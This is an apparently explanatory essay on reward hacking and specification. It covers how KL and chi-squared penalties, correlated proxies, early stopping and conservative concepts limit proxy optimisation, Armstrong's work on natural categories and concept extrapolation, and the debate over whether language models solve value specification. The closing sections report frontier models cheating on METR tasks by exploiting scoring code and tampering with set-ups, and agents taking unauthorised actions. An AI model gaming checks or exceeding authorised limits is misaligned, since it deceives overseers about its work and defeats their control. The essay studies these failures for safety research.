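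Suppose the original chatbot's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and that these high scores are due entirely to error. The trained chatbot gives answers that score above $t$ with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the original. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Threshold $t$ | How often the chatbot exceeds it | Gain in average proxy score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
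| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

As the extreme answers become rarer, the penalty shrinks towards zero but the gain stays the same. The chatbot could raise its average score to any level by replacing the 10 with a larger number, still with almost no penalty and no improvement in quality. If the errors are light-tailed, the gain in score must shrink as the divergence shrinks. If they are also independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises the quality of the best policy without limit. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors don't seem to be independent of quality in practice.

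The theorem proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but whether training finds them depends on how it proceeds. A reward with an upper limit, such as Armstrong's bounded task score, rules this failure out. Capping only the average isn't enough, because the agent could reach the cap with a few extremely high scores and otherwise behave like the original policy.

Kwa and colleagues also consider developers who hold the divergence at a fixed value. They imagine an agent that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it cheats, and how extreme the cheating is. The agent can raise its score without increasing the divergence by making the cheating more extreme, but it must then cheat less often or give worse ordinary answers. Once most of the score comes from cheating, giving worse ordinary answers lowers the score less than cheating less often does. They think such an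 agent would probably end up no more useful than the original.

They tested whether reward models really have heavy tails, using two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by another chatbot looked roughly normal. A search for texts that would exploit this model found very little. Using the best text from this search 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. This is good evidence that the penalty's failure wasn't an immediate problem for these two models, though the larger one's scores on random strings of text were more ambiguous. It is much weaker evidence about the larger reward models that developers use now.

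### Proxies that track the goal under ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want in familiar situations. *Correlated Proxies* formalises this by calling a proxy $r$-correlated if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. The definition doesn't limit how wrong the proxy can be elsewhere. In the paper's traffic simulation, maximising average speed lengthens commutes because the trained cars block the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

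This definition is much easier for designers to check than a proxy's error over everything an agent might do, because they can have people judge a sample of ordinary behaviour and compare those judgements with the proxy. The correlation stops giving protection once an agent moves far enough from ordinary behaviour, so designers also need to know how far it can safely move.

The answer uses a different measure of distance, chi-squared divergence:

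$$\chi^2(\mu \| \mu_0) = \sum_x \mu(x)\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\mu_0(x)} - 1\right)$$

Here $x$ is a situation together with an action, and $\mu(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ are how often it occurs under the agent's policy and the reference policy. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ be the agent's average gains over the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The paper proves that

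$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof splits the proxy, in these units, into $r$ times the true reward plus a leftover part that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. An agent can raise the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The leftover part can therefore account for at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy's gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

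The formula gives how exact the proxy must be for a given departure from the reference policy. For a quantilizer that makes a single choice, $\chi^2$ is at most $1/q - 1$. If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, a guaranteed improvement requires the following correlations.

| Fraction kept, $q$ | Chi-squared divergence | Gain in proxy (standard deviations) | Correlation needed |
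|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.8 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 99 | 2.7 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3.4 | 0.994 |

An agent that only avoids the worse half of ordinary behaviour can use a mediocre proxy, but an agent that picks from the top 0.1% needs a nearly perfect one. These requirements are for the worst case, and an agent with a weaker proxy will often improve anyway.

Rare catastrophes are a problem here too. Suppose the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome that reduces the true reward by a million units. This alone gives that reward a standard deviation of about 1,000 units, so a guarantee stated in standard deviations barely constrains everyday results. People who judged 10,000 samples would probably not see the catastrophe, so their estimate of the correlation would leave it out.

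### Why chi-squared differs from KL

Chi-squared divergence penalises unusual behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the agent gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, the logarithm in the KL formula is about 7, while the matching term in the chi-squared formula is 999. At a million times as often, they are about 14 and 999,999. In the example of the chatbot that occasionally makes an enormous error, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to 100 million as the KL divergence falls towards zero. In general, if the errors have finite variance, a small chi-squared divergence allows only a small gain from error.

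Another difference is that the method in *Correlated Proxies* compares how often each situation occurs, which researchers call the occupancy measure, while the usual penalty compares the agent's choice in each situation with the reference policy's. Small changes in those choices can add up. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy counted the cost of insulin, so a controller gave slightly less than the reference policy each time, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures detects this. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply and stops, but not for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

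The researchers tested penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. The last setting is a small grid world in which a robot should water tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato appear watered.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
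|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the reference policy. The usual penalty prevented the disastrous results, but it barely improved on the reference policy for the pandemic and didn't improve on it for glucose. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures beat the reference policy in every case. Switching to occupancy measures seems to matter more than switching to chi-squared, since a KL penalty on occupancy measures also did well for glucose, at −48.9.

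These results show each method at the penalty weight that gave the most true reward. Designers who need a proxy can't choose the weight this way, because they can't measure the true reward. The theorem suggests a weight that depends only on $r$ and the spread of the proxy's scores. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of weights, so a guessed weight is more likely to work.

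### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the earlier method relies too heavily on the particular proxy it optimises and gives only a weak guarantee for the worst of those true rewards. They train the agent against an imaginary adversary, which looks at the agent's policy and picks the true reward that makes it look worst, subject to the correlation $r$. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula. In the same units as before, the agent's guaranteed gain is

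$$r\,G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\left(\chi^2 - G_{\text{proxy}}^2\right)}$$

For an agent that picks from the top 10% with a correlation of 0.9, the older bound guarantees a gain of 0.50 standard deviations and the new one guarantees 0.52. The two bounds rise above zero at exactly the same point, so the new one can't rule out reward hacking for any policy where the old one couldn't, but it is better for choosing between policies. The new method also penalises straying more heavily when the proxy is poor. Its penalty has a weight of $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, compared with $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ for the old method if the proxy is in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, these weights are 0.48 and 0.44, but with a correlation of 0.3 they are 3.2 and 0.95.

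Designers can narrow the adversary's options if they know that the true reward is a weighted sum of certain features, such as speed, braking and distance from other cars. The adversary can then change only the weights, and its choice of weights shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

Liu and colleagues report that their agents beat the earlier method on worst-case reward in every environment they tried. They trained the agents for this, so the more informative result is that the agents also had a higher and steadier average reward across a wide range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward. Neither method protects people in situations that the reference policy never reaches, because a correlation measured under that policy places no limit on how low the adversary can make the true reward there. An agent therefore has to avoid those situations, even if some of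 them would be very good.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

A penalty changes what the agent is trying to maximise. Designers could instead keep the proxy unchanged and end training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains when stopping early helps by treating training as movement through a geometric shape.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Together, the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. The proxy and the true reward rise fastest in different directions. Training first moves the point in the proxy's direction. When the point reaches a side, it slides along it in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, then along the next side, until it reaches the corner where the proxy is highest. Each turn takes its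 path further from the proxy's direction. If the angle between the path and the true reward's direction exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward falls while the proxy is still rising.

Designers don't need to know the true reward's direction to prevent this, only the largest angle it could make with the proxy's. Call that angle $\theta$. A step at an angle $\phi$ from the proxy's direction is certain to raise the true reward if

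$$\phi + \theta < 90^\circ$$

The early-stopping rule ends training when the next step would break this condition.

For example, suppose $\theta$ is 30 degrees, and the path turns first to 50 degrees from the proxy's direction and later to 70. Along the 50-degree side, each unit of movement raises the true reward by at least $\cos 80^\circ$, or 0.17. Along the 70-degree side, the true reward could fall by 0.17 per unit, so the rule stops the agent at the corner between the two sides. But if the true reward's direction is tilted 30 degrees from the proxy's towards the path, moving along the 70-degree side would raise the true reward by $\cos 40^\circ$, or 0.77 per unit. The designers give up that gain because they can't tell which case they are in. With a looser bound on the angle, they have to stop the agent sooner, and with a bound of 90 degrees they can't let it start.

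Stopping optimisation early helps only when the true reward would otherwise have fallen. Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in 30,400 tests in small simulated worlds, using proxies that blended the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of tests. In the other 80.7%, stopping early would have lowered the true reward or made no difference. These percentages would change with a different mix of worlds and proxies, but they suggest that a guarantee against this fairly common failure will often be unnecessary.

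### What the limits cost

The experiments with correlated proxies allow a rough estimate of how much usefulness is lost by limiting optimisation. Training on the true reward shows how much improvement over the reference policy was available. With the chi-squared penalty, the agent achieved about 84% of that improvement in the traffic experiment and 86% in the glucose experiment, but only 11% in the pandemic experiment, where the best of the six penalties tested achieved 21%. The pandemic agent probably had to behave very differently from the reference policy to do much better, and the penalty discourages that.

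Designers can avoid this cost if they know every way in which the proxy can fail. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, describes a robot whose sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty. The robot can put dirt in a bin, hide it under a rug, or pick it up and never deliver it. All three raise the proxy by 1 per piece of dirt, but only the bin counts towards the true reward. If the designers charge a cost of 1 for each of the other two, then in every episode

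$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}$$

A robot that is never allowed a cost above $K$ therefore has a true reward within $K$ of its proxy reward, however hard it optimises. The identity holds only because the cost term lists every exploit exactly. Osei tested an ordinary penalty rather than a hard limit on the cost, and the robot stopped hiding dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. The paper says the robot also abandoned no dirt, but the robot's cost of 1 with nothing hidden implies that it was still carrying a piece at the end.

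A quantilizer needs no such list, but its guarantee weakens as the task gets harder for the people it imitates. If they would find a working cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, an agent that reliably finds one has to make that outcome about a billion times as likely. Its guarantee then allows up to a billion times the harm that people cause in an average attempt.

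## Do AI systems that understand ordinary language still need exact definitions?

People rarely define their words. A teacher who asks a colleague to keep the pupils safe on a trip doesn't explain what "safe" means, and the colleague can still handle a cancelled train or a wasps' nest. Language models have learned much of the same vocabulary from human writing, so designers no longer have to define "sleep" or "harm" before a machine can use those words. That removes much of the work that Yudkowsky and Armstrong were arguing about. But a system can misapply a learned concept in situations unlike the ones it learned from, and it can interpret its designers' instructions correctly without following them.

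### Safe in one situation, unknown in the next

Armstrong ran into the problem of new situations while trying to get useful work out of low-impact AIs. In his asteroid scheme, two AIs, Alice and Bob, each supply one coordinate for a laser, and each assumes the other is off. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that this works only while neither AI can look around. If Alice and Bob are robots, Bob will see Alice moving and will need ever stranger explanations of how a machine that is off can move.

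They suggested that Bob could work out some general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", for when Alice is off. Bob would then build a robot that sticks to those concepts whatever it sees. Let $X$ now mean that Alice is on. The designers know that the concepts are safe given $\neg X$ and must extend them to $X$.

Many concepts agree completely about worlds in which Alice is off. One is "nothing happens given $\neg X$ and a nuclear war starts given $X$." As long as Alice is off, this describes low impact perfectly, so checking those worlds would not distinguish it from the concept the designers want. The nuclear war concept looks artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to write a rule that excludes artificial concepts and keeps ordinary ones.

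In *The president didn't die*, Armstrong posed the same problem using a public event. The designers know that their AI behaves well if the US president dies on 1 April, and they want it to behave equally well if the president lives. They can't ask for good behaviour directly because they can't define it. Armstrong considered six solutions and rejected them all.

Good behaviour might carry over to other situations by itself, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose the vice president is a warmonger who would start a nuclear war on taking office, and the AI's rule is to launch a coup if the vice president ever takes office. In the world where the president dies, this rule produces the same behaviour as "launch a coup on 2 April". An AI that had learned the second rule would overthrow a healthy president. Forbidding the AI to take the president's death into account doesn't help, because it can use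 the news reports instead.

It is worse to force the AI to believe in the death regardless of the evidence. The AI then has to suppose that a conspiracy is hiding the truth, and each time it fails to find the conspiracy, it has to suppose a larger and more powerful one. In a variant from Daniel Dewey, the AI learns normally, but whenever it makes a prediction, it assumes the president is dead. If that death would certainly have led to a war that destroyed Paris, the AI walks through the intact city, sees an army barracks, and starts digging for the remains of the barracks.

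Armstrong's last attempt let the AI value only facts other than the president's survival, such as whether there is a nuclear war. Those facts should mean the same thing whether or not the president is alive. But the AI could still use a "fact" that it defines as war if the president is dead and peace if the president is alive. An AI that tries to prevent this "fact" will prevent war if the president is dead, which is the case the designers checked, but will prevent peace if the president is alive.

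### Grue emeralds

Philosophers call this the new riddle of induction, which Nelson Goodman posed with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that the next emerald examined will be blue.

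*Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of university notes, explains that grue's odd two-part definition isn't a good reason to dismiss it, because green can be defined the same way. If "bleen" is the word for the opposite combination, an object is green if it is grue and someone has examined it, or bleen and nobody has. The notes also describe the reply that induction is reliable only for properties that are in some sense natural. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected the puzzle to people's "innate flair" for natural kinds, which designers can't assume an AI shares.

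Armstrong argued in *Green Emeralds, Grue Diamonds* that what counts as natural depends on the world. He imagined a planet where several green suns are always in the sky and a blue one rises and sets. Diamonds there look green until the blue sun rises and then look blue, so the inhabitants have an everyday word for things that change colour in this way. They can recognise a diamond by its hardness without checking the sky. On Earth, it would take a very contrived situation for someone to know that an object is currently grue without knowing its colour or the time.

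*Grue, Bleen, and natural categories* turns this observation into a test. Let $Z$ be the concept under test and $E$ the evidence that might turn up. $Z$ is natural with respect to $X$ if the following quantity stays the same whatever the evidence turns out to be:

$$\log \frac{P(X \wedge Z \mid E)\; P(\neg X \wedge \neg Z \mid E)}{P(X \wedge \neg Z \mid E)\; P(\neg X \wedge Z \mid E)}$$

Suppose there is an even chance that Alice is on and, independently, an even chance of a nuclear war. The AI then reads a news report that makes it 90% sure about the war but contains no information about Alice. The table gives the fraction inside the logarithm for an ordinary concept and an artificial one.

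| What the AI has learned | $Z$ is "war" | $Z$ is "war if Alice is on, peace if Alice is off" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 |
| 90% sure there is a war | 1 | 81 |
| 90% sure there is peace | 1 | 1/81 |

The ordinary concept passes the test and the artificial one fails badly, but real evidence gives less clear results. Armstrong noted that somebody is bound to write a sentence that links an object's colour to the time of day without revealing either, so even "green" would fail slightly. He saw no principled way to decide how much failure is too much. A concept could also pass by being ordinary nearly all the time and artificial occasionally. He proposed a further condition to rule out such mixtures but wasn't certain that it captured what he meant.

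A powerful AI could also change which concepts pass the test. If it hid every object in a box, smashed the clocks and installed bleen detectors everywhere, it would be easy to learn that something is currently bleen and hard to learn that it is blue. So when Armstrong applied the test to the asteroid in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, he defined the evidence as a theoretical sample of the world that the AI couldn't physically affect.

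That post also added a numerical limit. Bob's robot could value only facts whose probability changes by less than a factor of 100 when Alice is turned on. Meeting another robot is almost impossible if Alice is off and almost certain if Alice is on, so that fact is excluded. The robot should therefore carry on as before when it sees Alice. The laser cuts the asteroid's chance of hitting Earth only about tenfold, so the robot can still care about that. But a hundredfold limit is far too loose for something like nuclear war, as came up in the discussion under the post. If the chance of war is 1 in 10,000 with Alice off, the limit allows a chance of almost 1 in 100 with Alice on. One suggestion was to lower the limit to 2 and exempt the asteroid. Armstrong wrote that he wasn't sure the idea was sound.

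Grue also matters for the argument about iron. A definition in a penalty can be wrong, as when "iron" means the wrong substance, but it has to be wrong in the same way whether the AI is on or off, so that the error appears on both sides of the comparison. Suppose instead that the AI has learned a concept that means the iron in the air if the AI is off, and the iron that was in the air last year if it is on. The measure would then hardly change whatever the AI did.

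### Carrying a concept into a new situation

In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong described the wider problem, which he calls model splintering. It happens when the features that designers used to define a goal break down in a new situation. Concept extrapolation means extending the goal to that situation. Physicists have done this with their own concepts. The concept of energy changed with relativity but had a clear successor. Temperature had at least two successors, one a quantity in thermodynamics and another how hot or cold people feel.

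In Armstrong's toy example, an AI learns its reward from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad", so the pictures don't show whether the reward is for the smile or for the word. Then the AI gains the ability to change the writing, so it can produce a miserable face labelled "happy". Armstrong wants the AI to detect that two features which always went together have separated, and to propose a candidate reward for each. People could then say which one they meant.

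This is practical only if there are few candidates. Another of his examples uses pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, in which both are 0 or both are 1. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of a single zero predicts the label just as well, and so do hundreds of other details. Armstrong's group found that pictures without labels can narrow the choice. If many of them show a 0 above a 1, the relevant question is whether the label goes with the top digit or the bottom one. If they show digits whose left and right halves don't match, other features matter. So designers need examples of how the label's features can occur separately, which is much less demanding than defining the label exactly, but the system could still fail if features separate in a way nobody has yet seen.

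Armstrong thinks that concept extrapolation could also help make an AI care about iron itself and not a sensor reading. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The goal that best fits this training is to produce more such videos. But "make people happy" fits nearly as well, and an AI with a good model of the world would find it much more easily than a goal about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers can rule out the goal about videos, the next candidate may be close to what they want. Armstrong said he believed this strongly but had not proved it. A comment on *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* gives a reason to share his belief. If natural concepts are discrete, so that no other natural concept lies arbitrarily close to "tree", people can agree on what the word means after seeing a few trees.

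Armstrong said designers could get good outcomes by "just pointing vaguely at good outcomes in the world" if extrapolation worked fantastically well. He didn't expect it to work that well, and the worse it works, the more training data designers will need. He also warned that physics may be a misleading guide, because its concepts usually have one clear successor. The two cases also differ because physicists can test a new definition of energy by experiment, while no experiment will show an AI that it has extended "flourishing" in a way people would hate.

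Armstrong's more recent *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026) uses the example of an AI that relies on uncoerced feedback from a reliably informed human. He argues that this phrase is meaningful but that nobody can define it formally. Such feedback is also only one of the things people want, since nobody would like an AI to take over the world to get the most reliable feedback possible. In a complicated situation, the AI would have to find whatever comes closest to the phrase. In 2012 Armstrong thought he could define iron in a few weeks, but he now thinks no amount of work would produce an exact definition of a term like "uncoerced feedback".

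### Keeping to clear cases

Designers might instead try to keep an AI away from cases where a concept is in doubt. *Conservative concept*, an Arbital article, begins with the tendency of a learner to settle on the simplest rule that fits its examples. Suppose someone has a concept in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it. Several rules fit:

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
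| Odd numbers | infinitely many, including −1 and $9^{999}$ |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A conservative concept is a fairly simple rule that accepts as little as possible beyond the examples. A rule that accepts only the examples themselves is too narrow, because an AI that followed it could never make anything new.

The article's main example is an AI making a burrito. If it learns the simplest rule that separates burritos from other things, that rule doesn't exclude poison unless the designers have shown it a poisoned burrito labeled as wrong. They might do that for botulinum and then find that they also needed examples with ricin and radioactive iodine. A conservative AI would stay close to the good burritos it has seen, none of which was poisonous. This would protect against poisons the designers had never thought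 of, much as a quantilizer limits harms that its designers never listed.

The same caution can apply to methods. A conservative planner makes a burrito the way people normally do, by buying ingredients and cooking them, rather than by building nanomachines to assemble one. If an unusual step would be better, the AI can flag it and let the user decide. As long as the AI only makes ordinary burritos, nobody has to settle whether some strange rolled object counts as one.

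How well this works depends on what "close" means. A burrito with a tiny dose of botulinum is extremely similar to a safe one in weight, ingredients and appearance, so the AI needs a measure of similarity that counts that tiny difference as large. Even so, according to the article, a conservative concept may still contain some dangerous cases, and the AI may find them under strong enough optimisation. Prohibitions need the opposite treatment. If designers tell an AI not to harm anyone, they want its concept of harm to cover more than things very like their examples.

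Christiano (2016) objected that the article conflated two hopes. Designers may hope that the AI extends "burrito" to new cases in the way they intend, and he felt hopeless about that. Or they may define a burrito as anything that some real checking process would accept if it had enough time, and hope only that the AI makes no mistakes about the process. In that case, he argued, conservatism needs no special design. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will use it, because making definite burritos earns it a high reward. This seems right, but safety then depends entirely on the checking process, which has to recognise every poison.

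### The dispute over GPT-4

By 2023 an AI system could predict what people would think of a poisoned burrito. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that researchers at MIRI should conclude that aligning AI is easier than they had thought. Readers have often taken him to claim that MIRI expected AIs not to understand human values, but he asks them above all not to read his post that way.

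Barnett's claim required more of an AI than understanding values, but less than caring about them. An AI that understood values perfectly might still lie about them or stay silent, and its knowledge would then be no use to designers. They need a function they can consult, which takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to being one, because people could describe situations to it and get judgements nearly as good as an average person's. He expected later models that could also handle images to be an adequate "human value function".

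Barnett collected evidence that MIRI had once thought this hard. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

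According to Barnett's summary, MIRI replied that nearly all the difficulty is in getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal, rather than in choosing the goal. On this view, even if GPT-4 can describe human values, that is no reason to think it cares about them. Barnett answered that MIRI had treated both problems as hard. He also quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who said that the two of them had not expected AIs to become so good at language so early, and that this had changed some of their views.

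Barnett seems right that people once saw specification as a large problem in its own right and that language models have made it much smaller. In the iron debate, for example, Armstrong's critic thought that a machine able to refer to iron would be most of the way to referring to human preferences, and models now handle both terms easily.

It is less clear that the function would be good enough to maximise. Barnett set the standard at an ordinary person's judgement, and he thought it unreasonable to ask for more, since *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* was about the judgements in an ordinary brain. An ordinary person would certainly have rejected the exploding gas main. But an optimiser would search for outcomes that the judge rates too highly, and chatbots trained too hard against a learned judge do get worse. The judge is also given only a description of each outcome. If a summary of a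 lesson plan leaves out the emails at midnight, even the best judge can't take them into account.

A model's grasp of ordinary language helps designers most when the search is weak, or when the judge vetoes plans that something else has proposed. It helps much less when an AI can search without limit for the outcome with the highest rating. Barnett accepted that getting an AI to care about the function at all was a separate problem, which his argument didn't solve.

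### Broad principles and fixed rules

Developers have been testing how well vague instructions work. In constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, a model judges answers against a list of written principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ratings. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) cut the list to a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models they trained generalised from it to behaviour it doesn't mention. For example, these models stopped expressing a desire for power. More detailed lists still gave finer control over particular harms.

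That experiment is now old, and it mostly measured what chatbots say in conversation. It shows that a learned concept can fill in much that nobody wrote down, but it provides little evidence about agents that search for ways to complete a task.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies mainly on the models' judgement rather than on rules. According to the document, rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for someone to talk the model into misbehaving. But rules don't cover every situation, and a model that follows one rigidly where it serves no purpose may do harm. Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a bad rule. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, may generalise that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

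The constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. These apply only in flagrant cases, where the model knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing the forbidden thing. The constitution leaves doubtful cases to judgement, so "weapon" doesn't need an exact boundary. The prohibitions also restrict only the model's own actions and don't require it to stop other people from building weapons. The model can always obey all of them at once by refusing, and the null action gives Armstrong's penalty the same protection.

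Models may apply such broad instructions less well when they act as agents. In the office tasks from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models took unauthorised actions most often when requests were ambiguous, even though they had been told to ask. This may not have been a failure to understand, because the models could have noticed the ambiguity and carried on anyway.

### Cheating by models that know better

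There is clearer evidence that a model can understand what a user wants without being motivated to do it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported that several models had earned impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring code or tampering with the set-up instead of solving the problem. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 model whether the user had intended such behaviour, it answered no.

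A more exact statement of the user's intention would probably not have helped, since the model could already tell that it had departed from that intention. But inexact definitions may still have caused the problem earlier, during training. Developers train models on tasks that a program scores automatically, and if that program sometimes accepts a cheat, training rewards cheating. The model may learn what people mean by "solve the problem" and also learn that cheating can earn a high score. On this account, the scoring program's definition is the one that has to be right, because the model's understanding doesn't make up for errors in it.

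The problem remained a year later, in June 2026, when METR tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Cheating was common enough that METR calculated the result under three ways of scoring it, and it did not regard the figures as robust. Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 30 fail honestly and 30 are cheats. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% if the testers leave them out. Because "completing a task" is vague, the testers have to decide what it means before they can say how capable the model is.

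Exceeding what a user authorised is, by itself, weaker evidence about a model's motivation than o3's answer. A model may overstep because nobody made the limits clear, because it lost track of them during a long task, or because it gave more weight to finishing than to staying within them. A clearer definition would fix only the first of these problems.

o3's answer also supports only limited conclusions, because the model gave it in reply to a question and may not have been considering the user's intention at all while it was working. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) urges caution about the related claim that AIs are "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals that their developers don't share. It compares research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in animals. A model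 that exploits a scoring program may have a lasting aim of getting high scores, or it may only have a habit that training happened to reward.

The difference affects what the model will do in new situations. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses the fear that training produces strange drives that happen to earn high ratings but could turn catastrophic in a more powerful system or an unfamiliar setting. The essay presents this risk as serious but less worrying than Yudkowsky believes. This is Armstrong's problem applied to drives instead of concepts, since good behaviour in training fits many different motives, just as the green emeralds seen so far fit both "green" and "grue".

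Developers could learn more by asking a model to state the limits of a task before it starts, then giving it an opportunity to gain by crossing them and observing what it does. A model that states the limits wrongly needs better instructions, while one that states them correctly and crosses them anyway needs different training or less freedom to act.
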